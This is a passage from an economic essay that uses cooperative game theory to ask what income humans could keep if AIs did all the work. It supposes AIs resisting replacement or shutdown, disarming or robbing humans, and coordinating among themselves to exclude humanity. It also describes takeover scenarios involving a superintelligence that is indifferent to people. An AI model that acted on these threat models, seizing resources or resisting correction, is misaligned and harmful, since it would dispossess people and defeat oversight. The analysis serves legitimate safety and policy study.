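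People who do no useful work are therefore null players only if they also own nothing useful. They might own land, energy, machines, or legal claims such as shares in a company with data centres. Suppose for now that nobody can seize this property and that AIs respect the owners' title.

### A tenth of the energy

Suppose an economy needs compute and energy, and its output is the square root of the product of the two amounts. The AIs own all 100 units of compute and 90 of the 100 units of energy. Humans own the other 10 units of energy and do no work.

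Everyone together produces √(100 × 100) = 100, and the AIs alone produce √(100 × 90), or about 94.9. The humans can therefore keep at most about 5.1, and they may keep nothing, because energy is useless to them without compute.

In a competitive market, a unit of energy earns what one more unit would add to production, which is about half a unit of output. Humans therefore earn 5 for their 10 units of energy. Compute has the same price, so the AIs earn 50 for their compute and 45 for their energy. Their total of 95 is slightly more than the 94.9 they could make by leaving.

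No other coalition can block this division either. A coalition with C units of compute and E units of energy can make √(C × E) on its own, while at market prices its members receive (C + E)/2. The average of C and E is never less than the square root of their product, so no coalition gains by leaving. This holds for any number of AIs and humans, whatever each of them owns.

The example gives the AIs nearly everything, but people and companies currently own the world's computers and power stations. If they kept all of them and their ownership was secure, AIs that left the coalition would have nothing to work with, and humans could keep as much as the whole output.

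### Why a market has a stable division

Shapley and Shubik prove a general version of this result. In their model of a market, each trader starts with some goods and can trade any fraction of them for other goods or money. The value a trader places on goods must be continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, and concave, meaning roughly that extra goods don't become more valuable to a trader who already has a lot. A coalition's worth is the most total value its members can get by sharing out their own goods among themselves. Shapley and Shubik call this a market game and prove that its core is never empty.

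One of their proofs uses competitive prices, at which the market clears when each trader makes the purchases and sales that leave them best off. If a coalition leaves and divides its goods differently, each member gets a bundle they could have bought in the market, so they would be no better off with it if they paid market prices. Those payments cancel out within the coalition because one member's purchases are another's sales. The members therefore get no more in total than they were already getting.

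If some traders leave a market, those who remain still form a market, so the game among any subset of the traders also has a non-empty core. This isn't true of all games with stable divisions. We can recast an example from Shapley and Shubik with three AIs and a human bloc. Any two AIs can make 1, any three players can make 1, and all four can make 2, but one AI paired with the humans makes nothing. Dividing the 2 units equally is stable, but if the humans left, the three AIs would have no stable way to divide their 1.

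AIs that trade divisible goods always have a stable division among themselves, so their cost of stability is zero. Humans in such a market therefore avoid the problem of the three AIs that needed the first 20 units of whatever humans added.

Shapley and Shubik also prove the converse, that any game whose subgames all have non-empty cores comes from some market. The goods in that market may be artificial, such as each player's own participation. But a market with a core may have no stable set, and so no standard of behaviour for the players to settle on. Shapley and Shubik show this by turning Lucas's ten-player game into a market with ten traders and ten goods.

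The coalitions' worths also don't determine what the market will pay. *Competitive Outcomes in the Cores of Market Games* (Shapley and Shubik, 1975) shows that any stable division of a market game is the only competitive outcome of some market with the same worths. If a single AI bargains with the human bloc, a human share of 1 is stable, so some market with the same floor and ceiling would pay humans 1 instead of 5. To predict humans' income, we need to know what they own and how scarce it is.

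### How close humans get to the market price

Competition between the AIs makes a large difference to what humans get. If all the AIs bargain as one, humans might get much less than 5. The table's figures for two AIs are based on each owning half of the AIs' compute and energy.

| Who bargains | Least that humans get | Most that humans get |
|---|---|---|
| One AI and a human bloc | 0 | 5.13 |
| Two AIs and a human bloc | 4.88 | 5.13 |
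| One AI and a vast number of small human owners | 0 | 5 |
| Two AIs and a vast number of small human owners | 5 | 5 |

With two AIs and many small owners, each AI could work with half of the owners and make 50. The whole economy makes 100, so in a stable division each of these groups gets exactly 50. An AI could then take on a few more owners, and each extra unit of energy would add half a unit of output. The AI would gain by recruiting any owner who got less than that, so all owners get the market price of half a unit of output per unit of energy. Like the workers in Restrepo's model, they don't undercut one another to zero, because the AIs can use all the available energy.

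*Atoms Revisited* describes more general results from the early 1970s, by Michael Farrell, by Jean Gabszewicz and Jean-François Mertens, and by Benyamin Shitovitz. They found that an economy with some very large traders can have the same stable outcomes as a perfectly competitive one, if those traders meet certain conditions on their size and character. Shitovitz, for example, assumed that the large traders were all of the same type. A few dominant AIs may therefore be enough to get humans the market price, as long as the AIs don't bargain as a single trader.

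Copying the whole economy also brings what humans receive closer to the market price, as Debreu and Scarf's theorem predicts. Suppose each copy in our example adds an AI with 100 units of compute and 90 of energy, and a group of people with 10 units of energy.

| Number of copies | Least that each human group gets | Most that each human group gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.13 |
| 2 | 4.88 | 5.06 |
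| 3 | 4.94 | 5.04 |
| 10 | 4.99 | 5.01 |

The range narrows because a larger economy has more possible coalitions. Suppose each human group gets 4.90 and each AI gets 95.10. This split is stable with two copies of the economy. With three copies, however, two of the AIs and all three human groups can do better by leaving together. They receive 204.90 in total under the split, but they own 200 units of compute and 210 of energy, which is enough to make about 204.94 on their own.

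*Core of a replica economy* (Border, 2006) proves the theorem for traders who always want more, prefer a mixture to either extreme and have no sudden jumps in their preferences. It first shows that traders of the same type must end up with the same goods. If they didn't, the worst-treated trader of each type could form a coalition and share their own goods so that each member got the average of what their type had received. This would leave the badly treated ones better off. The paper then shows that if no prices support an allocation, a large enough economy contains a coalition, with the right number of traders of each type, that can block it.

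### When a little matter is worth a lot

In the example, doubling both compute and energy doubles output. Some resources might instead be worth more per unit in larger quantities, in which case even a very small owner could add a lot of value.

A very advanced civilization might be limited by how much entropy, or disorder, it can dispose of, since all useful activity produces some. A black hole is a good place to put entropy because its capacity grows with the square of its mass. Suppose a coalition's worth is the square of the matter its members own. Then 100 units in one black hole are worth 10,000, while two separate black holes of 50 units are worth only 2,500 each.

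If humans own 1 unit of matter and the AIs own 99, humans can make 1 alone, the AIs can make 99² = 9,801 without them, and together they can make 100² = 10,000. The humans' floor is therefore 1 and their ceiling is 10,000 − 9,801 = 199. Their Shapley value is 100, however the AIs divide the other 99 units. By that standard, humans, who own 1% of the matter, get 1% of the total, which is 100 times what they could make alone.

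Humans might get far less, because the game is convex and any human share from 1 to 199 is stable. Competition among the AIs raised the minimum for energy, but it doesn't here. An AI with 10 units could leave with the humans, and together they would make 11² = 121. But that AI's Shapley value in the whole group is 1,000, so no sensible AI would leave to win over the humans.

Copying the economy doesn't narrow the range either. With two human owners of 1 unit each and 198 units belonging to AIs, each human owner's ceiling rises to 200² − 199² = 399, and the floor is still 1. A price per unit of matter also can't settle the division. In the original economy, the last unit adds 199, and pricing all 100 units at that rate would require 19,900, almost twice the total available.

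### What can erode an owner's income

Income from property can last much longer than income from work. If compute in the energy example grows from 100 units to 10,000 and nothing else changes, total output rises to 1,000 and the price of energy rises tenfold. Humans then earn 50, still 5% of the total. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, labour's share of income tends to zero as compute grows.

This depends on energy staying scarce. Suppose the AIs learn to produce as much extra energy as they like, perhaps from sunlight in space, at a cost of 0.2 units of output per unit. They won't pay humans more than that, so the humans' 10 units of energy earn 2 units of output.

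| | Total output, after the cost of extra energy | Humans' income | Humans' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units of compute, no substitute | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 10,000 units of compute, no substitute | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 100 units of compute, with a substitute | 145 | 2 | 1.4% |
| 10,000 units of compute, with a substitute | 12,520 | 2 | 0.016% |

Nobody has taken anything from the humans in the last two rows, and they can still sell all their energy. They have the same problem as workers whose pay cannot exceed the cost of replacing them with compute. Property is safest as a source of income if AIs can't make more of it or use something else instead. That may be true of some land and materials, but very capable AIs would probably be good at finding substitutes.

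If resources stay scarce, their rising price can hurt people who don't own them. Suppose humans need 4 units of energy to grow food and keep warm. If they own 10 units, they can use 4 and sell 6, whatever the price. But suppose they sold all 10 units for a fixed income of 5 a year, a fair price when there were 100 units of compute and 4 units of energy cost about 2. Once there are 10,000 units of compute, 4 units of energy cost about 20, and an income of 5 buys only about 1 unit. Treating humans as a single bloc also leaves out differences in what each person owns. If a few people own all 10 units, the others can't pay for energy at any price.

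Owners can also become poorer relative to others by spending their returns. Suppose all property earns 10% a year, the AIs reinvest everything, and humans spend half of what they earn. Humans become about 11 times richer over fifty years, but their wealth relative to that of the AIs falls by about 90%. They may not mind this relative decline if they care only about how much they can buy, but it matters if they have to bid against the AIs for land.

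In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) consider whether governments should give people cash or assets. Under universal basic capital, for example, each citizen would own shares, perhaps in AI companies, and live off the dividends. People with a cash income could buy such shares themselves, but Trammell and Ho suggest that many might save too little or invest badly, because they are used to living off their work and trusting the state to look after them. A government might therefore restrict sales of the assets. It might also own them on everyone's behalf, since some investments may be open only to large investors.

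The most extreme scheme they describe would give each citizen a device that could direct, shut down or even destroy some valuable equipment. They acknowledge that this could be extremely dangerous if done badly. But it would let humans stop departing AIs from using that equipment, which a share certificate alone cannot do.

### Rights to unclaimed resources in space

Giving people property usually means taking it from someone else. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann) proposes to avoid this by distributing resources in space that nobody owns yet. The proposal builds on an idea from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. On an "Inheritance Day", everyone alive would receive an equal, permanent and tradeable share of the universe's unclaimed resources. There would be no second distribution, so people would provide for their descendants out of their own shares.

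Suppose the AIs own 100 units of compute, and all 100 units of energy are in space and unclaimed. If anyone who gets there can use the energy, the AIs can make 100 alone and the humans' ceiling is zero. If humans own the energy, the AIs can make nothing without them, so the humans' ceiling is 100, and in a competitive market they earn 50. Humans wouldn't need to be able to reach or use the energy themselves, but the AIs would have to respect humans' ownership of it.

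Peterson and colleagues also object to the traditional way of claiming empty land, by occupying and developing it, because rivals waste resources racing to be first. They argue that with clear titles and low enough trading costs, people would sell or lease resources to whoever could use them best, regardless of who originally owned them. Because the universe is so large, even a badly designed distribution might make everyone rich. They quote the investor Jaan Tallinn's calculation that a single galaxy, out of 100 billion, would provide about 50 star systems for each person alive.

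Nobody has worked out what an equal share of space would be, since people may disagree about what its different parts are worth. Two people can divide something by having one cut and the other choose, but Peterson and colleagues say that dividing space among billions remains a complex problem. They also mention Poland's privatization after communism, in which 27 million people received vouchers for funds that held shares in state companies.

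Under this proposal, a trust would hold most of each person's share and release it gradually, as rich families' trusts do for their children. People would not be able to sell everything at once, because nobody has experience managing such property.

A gradual release may not be enough. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments help delay superintelligence until 2040. In its epilogue, people can trade claims on space for assets on Earth, and some buy up other people's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a 2026 essay, compares this to Russia's privatization, where many people sold their shares in state companies cheaply and a few owners gained control within a decade. The essay accepts that even the poor in this future would be rich by today's standards. But if resources buy computing power and years of life, someone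 with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one.

The essay proposes a ban on selling the shares, using them as collateral or leasing them for a thousand years. The ban would have to allow shorter leases. If humans in the energy example couldn't rent out their 10 units at all, the AIs would make 94.9 without them and the humans would earn nothing.

Another option in the essay is to allocate resources in stages, starting with everything within 1,000 light years and leaving each more distant shell for a later competition or civic process. Society could correct mistakes between rounds. One reader objected that people might copy themselves to win more in later rounds, and the author replied that copies could count as a single person.

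People could also receive the benefits without owning any part of space. The World Economic Forum's *Could space mining benefit everyone?* (2016) proposes an international body that would license space mining and charge royalties. A fund, perhaps under the World Bank, would use the money to pay everyone a yearly dividend. *Splitting the Sun Equally* suggests that people could assign their share of the Sun directly to projects they support, since they could do little with the resources until some of those projects were complete. That would remove the temptation to sell their shares cheaply, but also many of the advantages of a market.

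All of these schemes would be harder to introduce once someone had started using the resources. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a single country or company with a temporary technological lead could grab the solar system's unowned resources. Distributing them later would then mean taking them from an owner powerful enough to resist.

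## What changes when a coalition can harm or rob those outside it?

So far, we have assumed that AIs leaving a coalition take only what belongs to them. If they can also take what belongs to humans, their worth v(A) rises, and the ceiling on what humans can receive, v(N) − v(A), falls by the same amount.

### Robbery and retaliation

In the energy example, the humans' ceiling was about 5.1 because AIs that left had to do without the humans' 10 of the 100 units of energy. If the AIs can seize those 10 units when they leave, they can make the full 100 alone and the ceiling falls to zero. The energy is as scarce and useful as before, but the AIs no longer need the humans' consent to use it.

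Suppose humans can respond to the seizure by destroying 3 units of output, perhaps by sabotaging power lines. The AIs would end up with 97, so the ceiling would be 3. If humans could instead make all of their own energy useless before the AIs reached it, the AIs would have only their own 90 units and the ceiling would again be 5.1.

Robbery can leave humans with less than they could make if the AIs left them in peace. In the first game with two AIs and a human bloc, humans could make 10 alone, and a stable division gave them between 10 and 15. If the two AIs can take those 10 units when they leave together, v(A) rises from 85 to 95. A stable division then gives humans between 0 and 5, at most half of the 10 they could make in peace.

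Mohseni combines what humans supply with the harm they can do in part (ii) of his Theorem 1. As before, an AI that doesn't care about humans makes κ(1 − x) if it gives them a share x of the resources, and κθ if it does without them. Now suppose that if bargaining fails, humans can also impose a cost on the AI equal to a fraction γ of κ, its full output. The AI then prefers an agreement only if

κ(1 − x) > κθ − κγ, which means x < 1 − θ + γ.

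He assumes γ is no larger than θ. If the AI could make 90% of its full output without humans, and humans could destroy 5%, it would accept giving them up to 15% of the resources. If it could make everything without them, as the AIs can after seizing the energy, the limit would be γ alone. With γ at 3%, humans could be better off than they were before AI only if resources became more than 33 times as productive in their hands.

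This kind of leverage shrinks as the AI becomes more productive. Suppose its output grows from 100 to 10,000 and humans can still destroy only 3 units. The AI would still give up 3 units of output to avoid the damage, but each unit of land or energy now produces a hundred times as much, so it would give up only a hundredth as much land or energy. An AI that shares only to avoid damage would be better off if humans did not exist, so it has a reason to disarm them. Mohseni still recommends that humans preserve their ability to do damage, because it is the only leverage they have over an AI that neither needs them nor cares about them.

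### What the players left behind will do

Once coalitions can harm each other, we can't say what a coalition is worth without assuming how everyone else will react to it. *Buck-passing Dumping in a Pure Exchange Game of Bads* (Abe, 2020) reviews several such assumptions. One goes back to Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg in 1960, and is that the outsiders will do their worst, so a coalition is worth only what it can secure in that case. Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens proposed another in 1997, that the outsiders will split up and each look after themselves.

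In the energy example, the convention determines whether the humans' threat counts. If the AIs must expect the worst, their worth is 97 and the ceiling is 3. But if sabotage would leave the humans worse off, self-interested humans wouldn't do it, so the AIs' worth would be 100 and the ceiling zero.

A coalition that expects the worst can never count on more than it would under the other convention, so it has less reason to leave, and the core is at least as large. This can make a division look more stable than it is, because its apparent stability may depend on threats that nobody would carry out.

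Other reactions are possible too. Suppose each of three AIs can run a power plant that earns its owner 5 but heats the planet, which costs every AI 3, including the owner. If all three plants run, each AI gets 5 − 9 = −4, so they do best by agreeing to run none, which gives each of them 0. Suppose AI 1 breaks the agreement and the other two stay together. Running a plant would earn the pair 5 and cost them 6, so they keep theirs closed, and AI 1 gets 5 − 3 = 2. Any of the three could do the same, so each would need at least 2 to stay, or 6 in total. The agreement gives them 0 to divide, so the core is empty.

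If the other two split up when AI 1 leaves, each runs its own plant, because it earns 5 and bears only 3 of the cost. AI 1 then gets −4, which is worse than staying. A pair would also lose by leaving, since the third AI's plant would cost them 6. It is therefore stable for all three to run no plants and get 0 each. *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities*, in which Chander and Tulkens set out their convention, proves a similar result for countries that pollute one another. The core of their game is non-empty and contains a plan that combines coordinated cuts in pollution with payments between countries.

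It is hard to say which convention fits AIs best. Once AI 1 had left, the other two would do better to stay together, but they could deter it from leaving by committing in advance to split up. An AI that could prove to others how it would react might be able to make such a commitment.

### Dumping waste on someone else

An agreement can also be unstable because any group can shift harm onto those outside it. Shapley and Shubik studied this in *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities* (1969), using a game about garbage. Suppose each player has one bag of waste and must dump it on somebody's ground, where it does 1 unit of damage. A coalition dumps its bags on the outsiders, who dump theirs on the coalition. If everyone is in the coalition, there are no outsiders to dump on, so the members bear the damage from all the bags.

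With four players, any three can dump their bags on the fourth and receive only one bag in return, so the worth of a trio is −1. The worth of the whole group is −4. In a stable division, no trio would accept more than 1 unit of damage, counting any payments between the players, so the fourth player must bear at least 3. This is true of each player, so together they would have to bear at least 12. There are only 4 bags, so the core is empty. With three players, each would have to bear at least 2, a total of 6, and there are only 3 bags. A stable division exists only with two players, and each of them bears 1.

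Nakayama's *Garbage Gameと排除費用について* uses the game to analyse Tokyo's "garbage war". Most of the city's waste flowed into one district, Koto, which eventually revolted, and the governor proposed that every district dispose of its own. If districts can't keep one another's waste out, the core is empty whatever amounts they produce. The nucleolus then favours the biggest polluters. For example, if three districts have 1, 1 and 4 bags, the one with 4 bears no damage and the others bear 3 each. A district with a lot of waste is a valuable ally because its allies don't have to receive that waste.

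Nakayama then allows any coalition to keep outsiders' waste out at a cost. The arrangement in which every district deals with its own waste becomes stable, because a coalition that left would still have its own waste and would also have to pay for protection.

Now suppose three AIs and a human bloc have one bag each, and only the AIs can protect their ground, which they can do without lowering their payoff. Any coalition made up only of AIs, even a single AI, has a worth of 0, because it can dump its bags on the humans and receive none in return. Any coalition that includes the humans has a worth of −4, because its own bags have to stay inside it and any AIs outside it dump theirs on the humans.

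In a stable division, each AI must therefore get at least 0. Humans must get at least −4, which is their worth alone, and the shares must add up to −4. So the core contains only one division, which gives each AI 0 and humans −4.

| Who can protect their ground for free | Core | Damage to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Empty | 1 in the nucleolus, but not stable |
| Only the AIs | One division | 4 |
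| Everyone | One division | 1 |

Humans may be better off in the unstable game, where they are as useful as any AI as allies and any player might be the next victim. When the AIs can protect themselves, all four bags end up on human ground and nobody can object. No AI gains by joining the humans, because it would then share the damage.

Unequal strength has a similar effect in Abe's version of the game, which rules out payments between players and assumes that those outside a coalition do it as much harm as they can. Suppose humans have 3 units of waste, AI 1 has 12 and AI 2 has 15. An agreement that everyone keeps their own waste is unstable, because the two AIs can dump all of theirs on humans, who can dump only 3 units in return.

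Abe calls it bullying when everyone else dumps their waste on the player with the least, and proves that this is always stable. In the example, humans end up with 27 units and dump their own 3 on one of the AIs. If AI 1 sided with the humans, AI 2 could dump 15 units on it, whereas it now ends up with 3 at most. If humans had 12 units to retaliate with, bullying and everyone keeping their own waste would both be stable. Under Chander and Tulkens's convention, Abe's game has no stable outcome.

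### Pillage

The ability to retaliate often depends on wealth, and robbery makes the robber richer. James Jordan's *Pillage and property* (2006) studies this in what he calls pillage games, in which any coalition can rob any less powerful one without cost or risk. Because power can depend on wealth, a coalition has no fixed worth, and the amount it can take depends on who owns what at the time.

One of the cases Jordan considers makes a coalition's power equal to its total wealth. Suppose AI 1 and AI 2 have 40 each and humans have 20. Either AI can take everything the humans have. Dividing the wealth equally doesn't help, because any two players can then rob the third. In fact, no division that gives all three players something is safe from robbery. If their wealth is unequal, the richest can rob the poorest, and if it is equal, two of them can rob the other. The only safe divisions give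 everything to one player or half each to two players:

| AI 1 | AI 2 | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 |

Humans are guaranteed nothing in this game, even if they can produce something alone, because a stronger player can take it. They keep their wealth only if they are at least as rich as any AI that might rob them. If the players look further ahead, a split of 50 for AI 1, 25 for AI 2 and 25 for humans might also last, because AI 2 could defend humans for fear of being robbed next.

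A coalition's power can come from its size as well as its wealth. In Jordan and Obadia's *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (2015), the larger coalition is more powerful, and wealth only breaks ties. Billions of people would do well under that rule if an AI counted as one player, but if each copy counted, an AI that can run billions of copies of itself might soon outnumber them.

*Asymmetric majority pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2023) allows some players to contribute more power than others, which is a more natural assumption about humans and advanced AIs. Suppose each AI would be stronger than humans even if humans owned everything. An AI could then rob humans of anything they had, so a division is safe from robbery only if it leaves humans with nothing.

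When agents can produce goods as well as seize them, a balance of power is usually too delicate to support every efficient allocation, according to *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009). An AI might refuse a project that would benefit everyone if the project would make humans, or another AI, strong enough to rob it.

### The jungle

Humans might still keep something if the stronger players don't want it. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) describes a model in which every player has a fixed rank and can take anything from a weaker player without a fight. Each player can consume only a limited amount. The strongest player takes its favourite combination of goods within its limit, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on. In the resulting equilibrium, nobody wants anything that a weaker player has.

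Suppose there are 100 units of energy, of which AI 1 can use 60 and AI 2 can use 30. Humans, the weakest player, get the remaining 10 only because neither AI can use it. If AI 1 learns to use 75, AI 2 gets 25 and humans get nothing, and they could not have prevented this.

Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without limits on consumption, the strongest player would take everything. They defend the limits as realistic because people can consume only so much. Such a limit is much less plausible for an AI that can always use more energy for its goal. Mohseni calls such goals insatiable, and in his model an AI with an insatiable goal gives up something it values whenever it leaves resources to humans.

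The AIs' preferences also matter. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, each player wants a single house and the strongest chooses first. If the strongest player's favourite is the house that everyone else likes least, the others lose very little. Humans would be in a similar position if AIs preferred sunlight and minerals in space to farmland on Earth, though an AI without limits might take the farmland as well.

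Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, under standard assumptions, the jungle equilibrium is efficient in the economist's sense. This doesn't protect the weakest player, since giving everything to one AI can also be efficient. Once goods have to be produced, even efficiency isn't guaranteed. For example, a strong AI might do humans a lot of unnecessary damage by building on fertile land when a desert would have served it equally well.

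The jungle model doesn't allow the weak to form coalitions against the strong. *Coalition formation under power relations* (2009) lets players form coalitions and makes each player's rank depend on which coalitions exist. It proves that a stable social order always exists. In this model, humans could rise from the bottom by joining a powerful coalition, but only if its members accepted them.

### Would a superintelligence spare people who are useful to it?

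A strong player may hold back because robbing people today leaves less to take tomorrow. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that this could restrain even an artificial superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. His example is a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc that humans own and produce.

Thompson begins with a superintelligence that humans can still punish, perhaps by fining it, limiting its computing power or cutting off its internet access. It trades for the zinc if it would lose more from the punishment than it would gain from theft, and if humans would rather punish the theft than let it pass. This deterrent can work even if human output is worth nothing, but Thompson accepts that it fails once the superintelligence is far stronger than any government.

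Thompson's next case has several superintelligences, each dominant in its own area, and people who can move between them. If one takes everything people have, they leave, and it loses part of their productive capacity. A superintelligence may therefore take only a moderate amount each year, in what Thompson calls a "market for theft".

People who can't move may also avoid being robbed of everything. A superintelligence that is their only ruler has what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest in what they produce. If it takes everything, they have less reason or ability to produce more, so it may prefer to tax them.

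The same condition covers both cases. Let F be what the superintelligence gets in the first year if it takes everything, L what it gets in each later year after doing so, and M what it gets each year if it is moderate. Let d be its discount factor, the value it places today on a unit it will receive next year. It chooses moderation if

d × (F − L) ≥ F − M.

Suppose F is 100, M is 60 and L is 20. If it takes everything, it gains 40 this year but loses 40 in every later year, so it holds back if d is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

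Human output doesn't have to be large for this argument to work. If F, M and L were all a thousand times smaller, the condition on d would be the same. But Thompson assumes that L is smaller than M, so the superintelligence always earns less after a complete robbery than it would from a moderate tax. It might earn more if it could use people's land and energy itself. We can include this by letting L be what it earns each year after replacing them:

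| Yearly earnings after replacing humans, L | Patience needed for moderation, d |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.8 |
| 60 or more | No amount is enough |

People are therefore safe only if the tax they can pay is worth more than the best other use of the resources they live on. If it is worth less, and replacing people brings losses at first but larger gains later, a patient superintelligence is more likely to replace them than an impatient one.

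Thompson uses comparative advantage to argue that human output would have value, since a superintelligence might have better things to do than make zinc. But as with Smith's horses, that output could be worth less than the land and energy that people need.

Being able to move helps only if people can take something valuable with them. In the energy example, humans do no work and probably can't carry their power stations and fields to another AI's territory, so the AI they left would lose nothing. They might still escape to a rival that left them alone, but it would need room for people who gave it nothing in return. The AIs could also agree not to compete for people, and Thompson accepts that this would leave people trapped.

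His bleakest case is a superintelligence that gets only one chance to rob people and has no stake in what happens afterwards. He adapts Peter Leeson's argument about trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The superintelligence will take any surplus, so people produce only what they need to survive. Since it cannot steal zinc that nobody has made yet, it has to pay in advance if it wants more, and people then make the zinc to repay the debt.

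Whether the coalition buys zinc on credit depends on how much it values the zinc and how long it has to wait. Suppose buying the zinc would be worth 20 to the coalition, and ignoring people and doing something else would be worth 15. Because the zinc arrives later, the coalition multiplies its value by a discount factor, d. It buys on credit only if 20d is at least 15, so d must be at least 0.75. If the zinc were worth only 14, the coalition wouldn't buy it, however patient it was.

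In Thompson's model, humans would then live at subsistence, and the superintelligence would ignore them because they had too little to be worth stealing. This reasoning applies to things people have yet to make, but land and energy exist whether people work or not. A superintelligence that wanted a subsistence farmer's land would have reason to take it even if the farmer produced nothing worth stealing.

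Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if humans can't punish the superintelligence, can't leave, and face one that is impatient. Judging by the table, it could also happen with a patient superintelligence if people's resources were worth more to it than their output. He accepts that even a superintelligence with a long-term interest in human output might enslave people, although he expects it to feed, educate and care for them if that made them more productive.

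Thompson also considers a superintelligence that needs nothing from humans. It would have little reason to rob them but might harm them as a side effect of its work, and he suggests that humans could pay it to stop. Suppose three AIs again have a power plant each, which earns its owner 5. This time the heat from each plant costs every AI only 1, but it costs humans 3. As a group, the AIs gain 2 from each plant, or 6 in total, while humans lose 9. Humans would therefore gain by paying the AIs between 6 and 9 to keep the plants closed, but humans would need at least 6 units of something that the AIs wanted and could not simply take.

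## Would AIs spare humans for fear of being excluded next?

Thompson's restraints all depended on what a superintelligence would lose in its dealings with people. Another argument for human safety is that AIs may defend human property to protect their own, because if some AIs rob humans, others may expect to be robbed later.

### One law for humans and AIs

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly want low prices and protection from theft and violence. If robots keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expects humans to live comfortably on their savings, even if the robots have very different values.

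Hanson's post doesn't explain why the robots would keep humans within their legal system, but Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* offers a reason. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's property, worth about $1 trillion, when they have enough votes to change the Constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because a seizure would make everyone else wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing.

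Assadi therefore proposes giving AIs the right to earn wages and own property. An AI with savings would have a stake in the property system. Even if humans did no work and lived entirely on rents, robbing them would weaken a rule that protects the AIs too.

His main historical example is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, where the Bolsheviks seized industry and requisitioned crops, and the economy collapsed. But they were taking from the people who produced things, during a civil war. Humans who only collected rents could lose everything without any factory shutting down. If robbing them harms the AIs, it must be mostly through the fear it causes among them.

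### How much fear is enough?

Suppose humans own 5 of 100 units of property and AIs own the other 95, with one AI owning 19. If the AIs seize the humans' 5 units and divide them in proportion to what each already owns, this AI ends up with 20. But suppose the seizure also creates a 5% chance that other AIs will later take everything it has. It then has 95% of 20 units on average, or 19, the same as before the seizure. If the added risk is more than 5%, it does better by leaving humans alone.

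The same calculation works for any numbers. An AI that cares only about how much property it can expect to keep should refuse to join the robbery if

added risk of losing everything > humans' share of all property.

A small human share is easier to protect than a large one. If humans own 0.1% of everything, a risk of just over one in a thousand of being excluded next is enough to deter an AI from robbing them. If humans own 90%, the AIs can become ten times richer by taking it, and only a risk of more than 90% would deter them. Humans own nearly everything now, so AIs have the most to gain from robbery while they are still poor, but that is also when they are weakest and need people most.

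Organizing the robbery is also risky, because any AI that the would-be robbers approach might report them. They need support because a law against theft holds as long as those with most of the power in a society will side with the victim, so they have to win over enough of them. Three AIs that held most of the power between them could probably agree to the robbery in private, but this would be much harder for thousands of AIs with a little power each.

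### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make a similar proposal from a different starting point. They argue that present law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The company that made an AI owns it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company would gain by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. A capable AI therefore has a reason to resist, which gives humans a stronger reason to shut it down.

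Courts can enforce small contracts between humans and AIs, such as an exchange of computing power for a cancer cure, but not a peace treaty, because if one side destroyed the other, nobody would be left to sue. Each small contract leaves both sides better off, and a war would end all future ones. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. AIs with property would also have something to lose, so courts could deter them with fines.

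As with Thompson's superintelligence, the prospect of trade restrains an AI only if the AI values the future gains more than what it could get by attacking now. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable for longer than many people think. But they accept that conflict could still occur, and claim a benefit only where the rights make some difference. The most capable AIs are the most likely exception, since they have the least to gain from human work and the least to fear from a war. Assadi tries to cover this case too, by describing AIs that may have no use for human work but respect human property because they want other AIs to respect theirs.

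### A line around humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that AIs might need property rights, but expect them to grant these only to one another. An AI could watch another AI take human property without fearing for its own, just as someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief. The added risk in the calculation above would then be close to zero, so even a tiny human share would be worth taking.

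They also expect AIs to have ways of trusting one another that humans can't use. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to make inspection possible, or jointly build a third AI that both trust to represent them. Humans couldn't join such a deal, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

Yudkowsky had already argued in his 2022 list *AGI Ruin* that if there are twenty superintelligences with different goals, the natural outcome is that they cooperate with one another and not with humanity. In terms of the core, the coalition of all AIs can hold together without humans. If it can also take everything humans own and needs none of their work, the most humans can get in any stable division is zero.

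Yudkowsky and Soares don't think that existing law would prevent AIs from excluding humans. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all of the important decisions. They think the human residents would almost certainly end up in control, though nobody could predict exactly how. They also doubt that there will be many rival AIs. One AI might outgrow the rest, or several might merge or build a common successor, and then no AI would need to worry about setting a precedent.

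### Would the line stay where the AIs drew it?

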